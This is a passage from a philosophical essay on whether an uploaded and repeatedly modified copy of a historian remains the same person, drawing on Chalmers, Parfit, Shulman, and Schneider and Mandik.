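Chalmers describes biological theories of identity, on which a person survives only as long as her brain or body does. If they are right, the historian died when the technicians sliced her brain, and careful tweaking cannot change that. Psychological theories instead require the right sort of continuity in memories and other mental states, which an unaltered copy might well have. Chalmers leans towards these theories but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to have his own brain destroyed and uploaded. In a survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical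 one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

The psychological view gets more complicated when the changes build up. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Shulman quotes, distinguished connectedness, the direct links between a person's mental states at two times, from continuity, which needs only overlapping chains of strong connections. If each round preserves 95 per cent of the links, every winner is very like its parent. After twenty rounds the chain is still unbroken, but only about 36 per cent of the direct links to the original woman remain. Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, describe a similar case, in which someone buys a series of brain enhancements, beginning with a mobile internet connection in the retina and then extra working memory. By 2250 the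 only real difference between that person and an AI of standard design is that the person used to be human.

Four years at university would change any living person too. To allow for this, the operator could send fifty unaltered copies of the historian through the same course and measure how much their memories, tastes and loyalties changed, even if they all failed the examinations. If the winner had changed no more than these copies, it would be hard to deny that it was as much the historian as they were. A closest-continuer theory, the other view that Chalmers describes, holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. On that theory, the winner might be the historian only if nobody was running a less altered copy. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on such outside facts.
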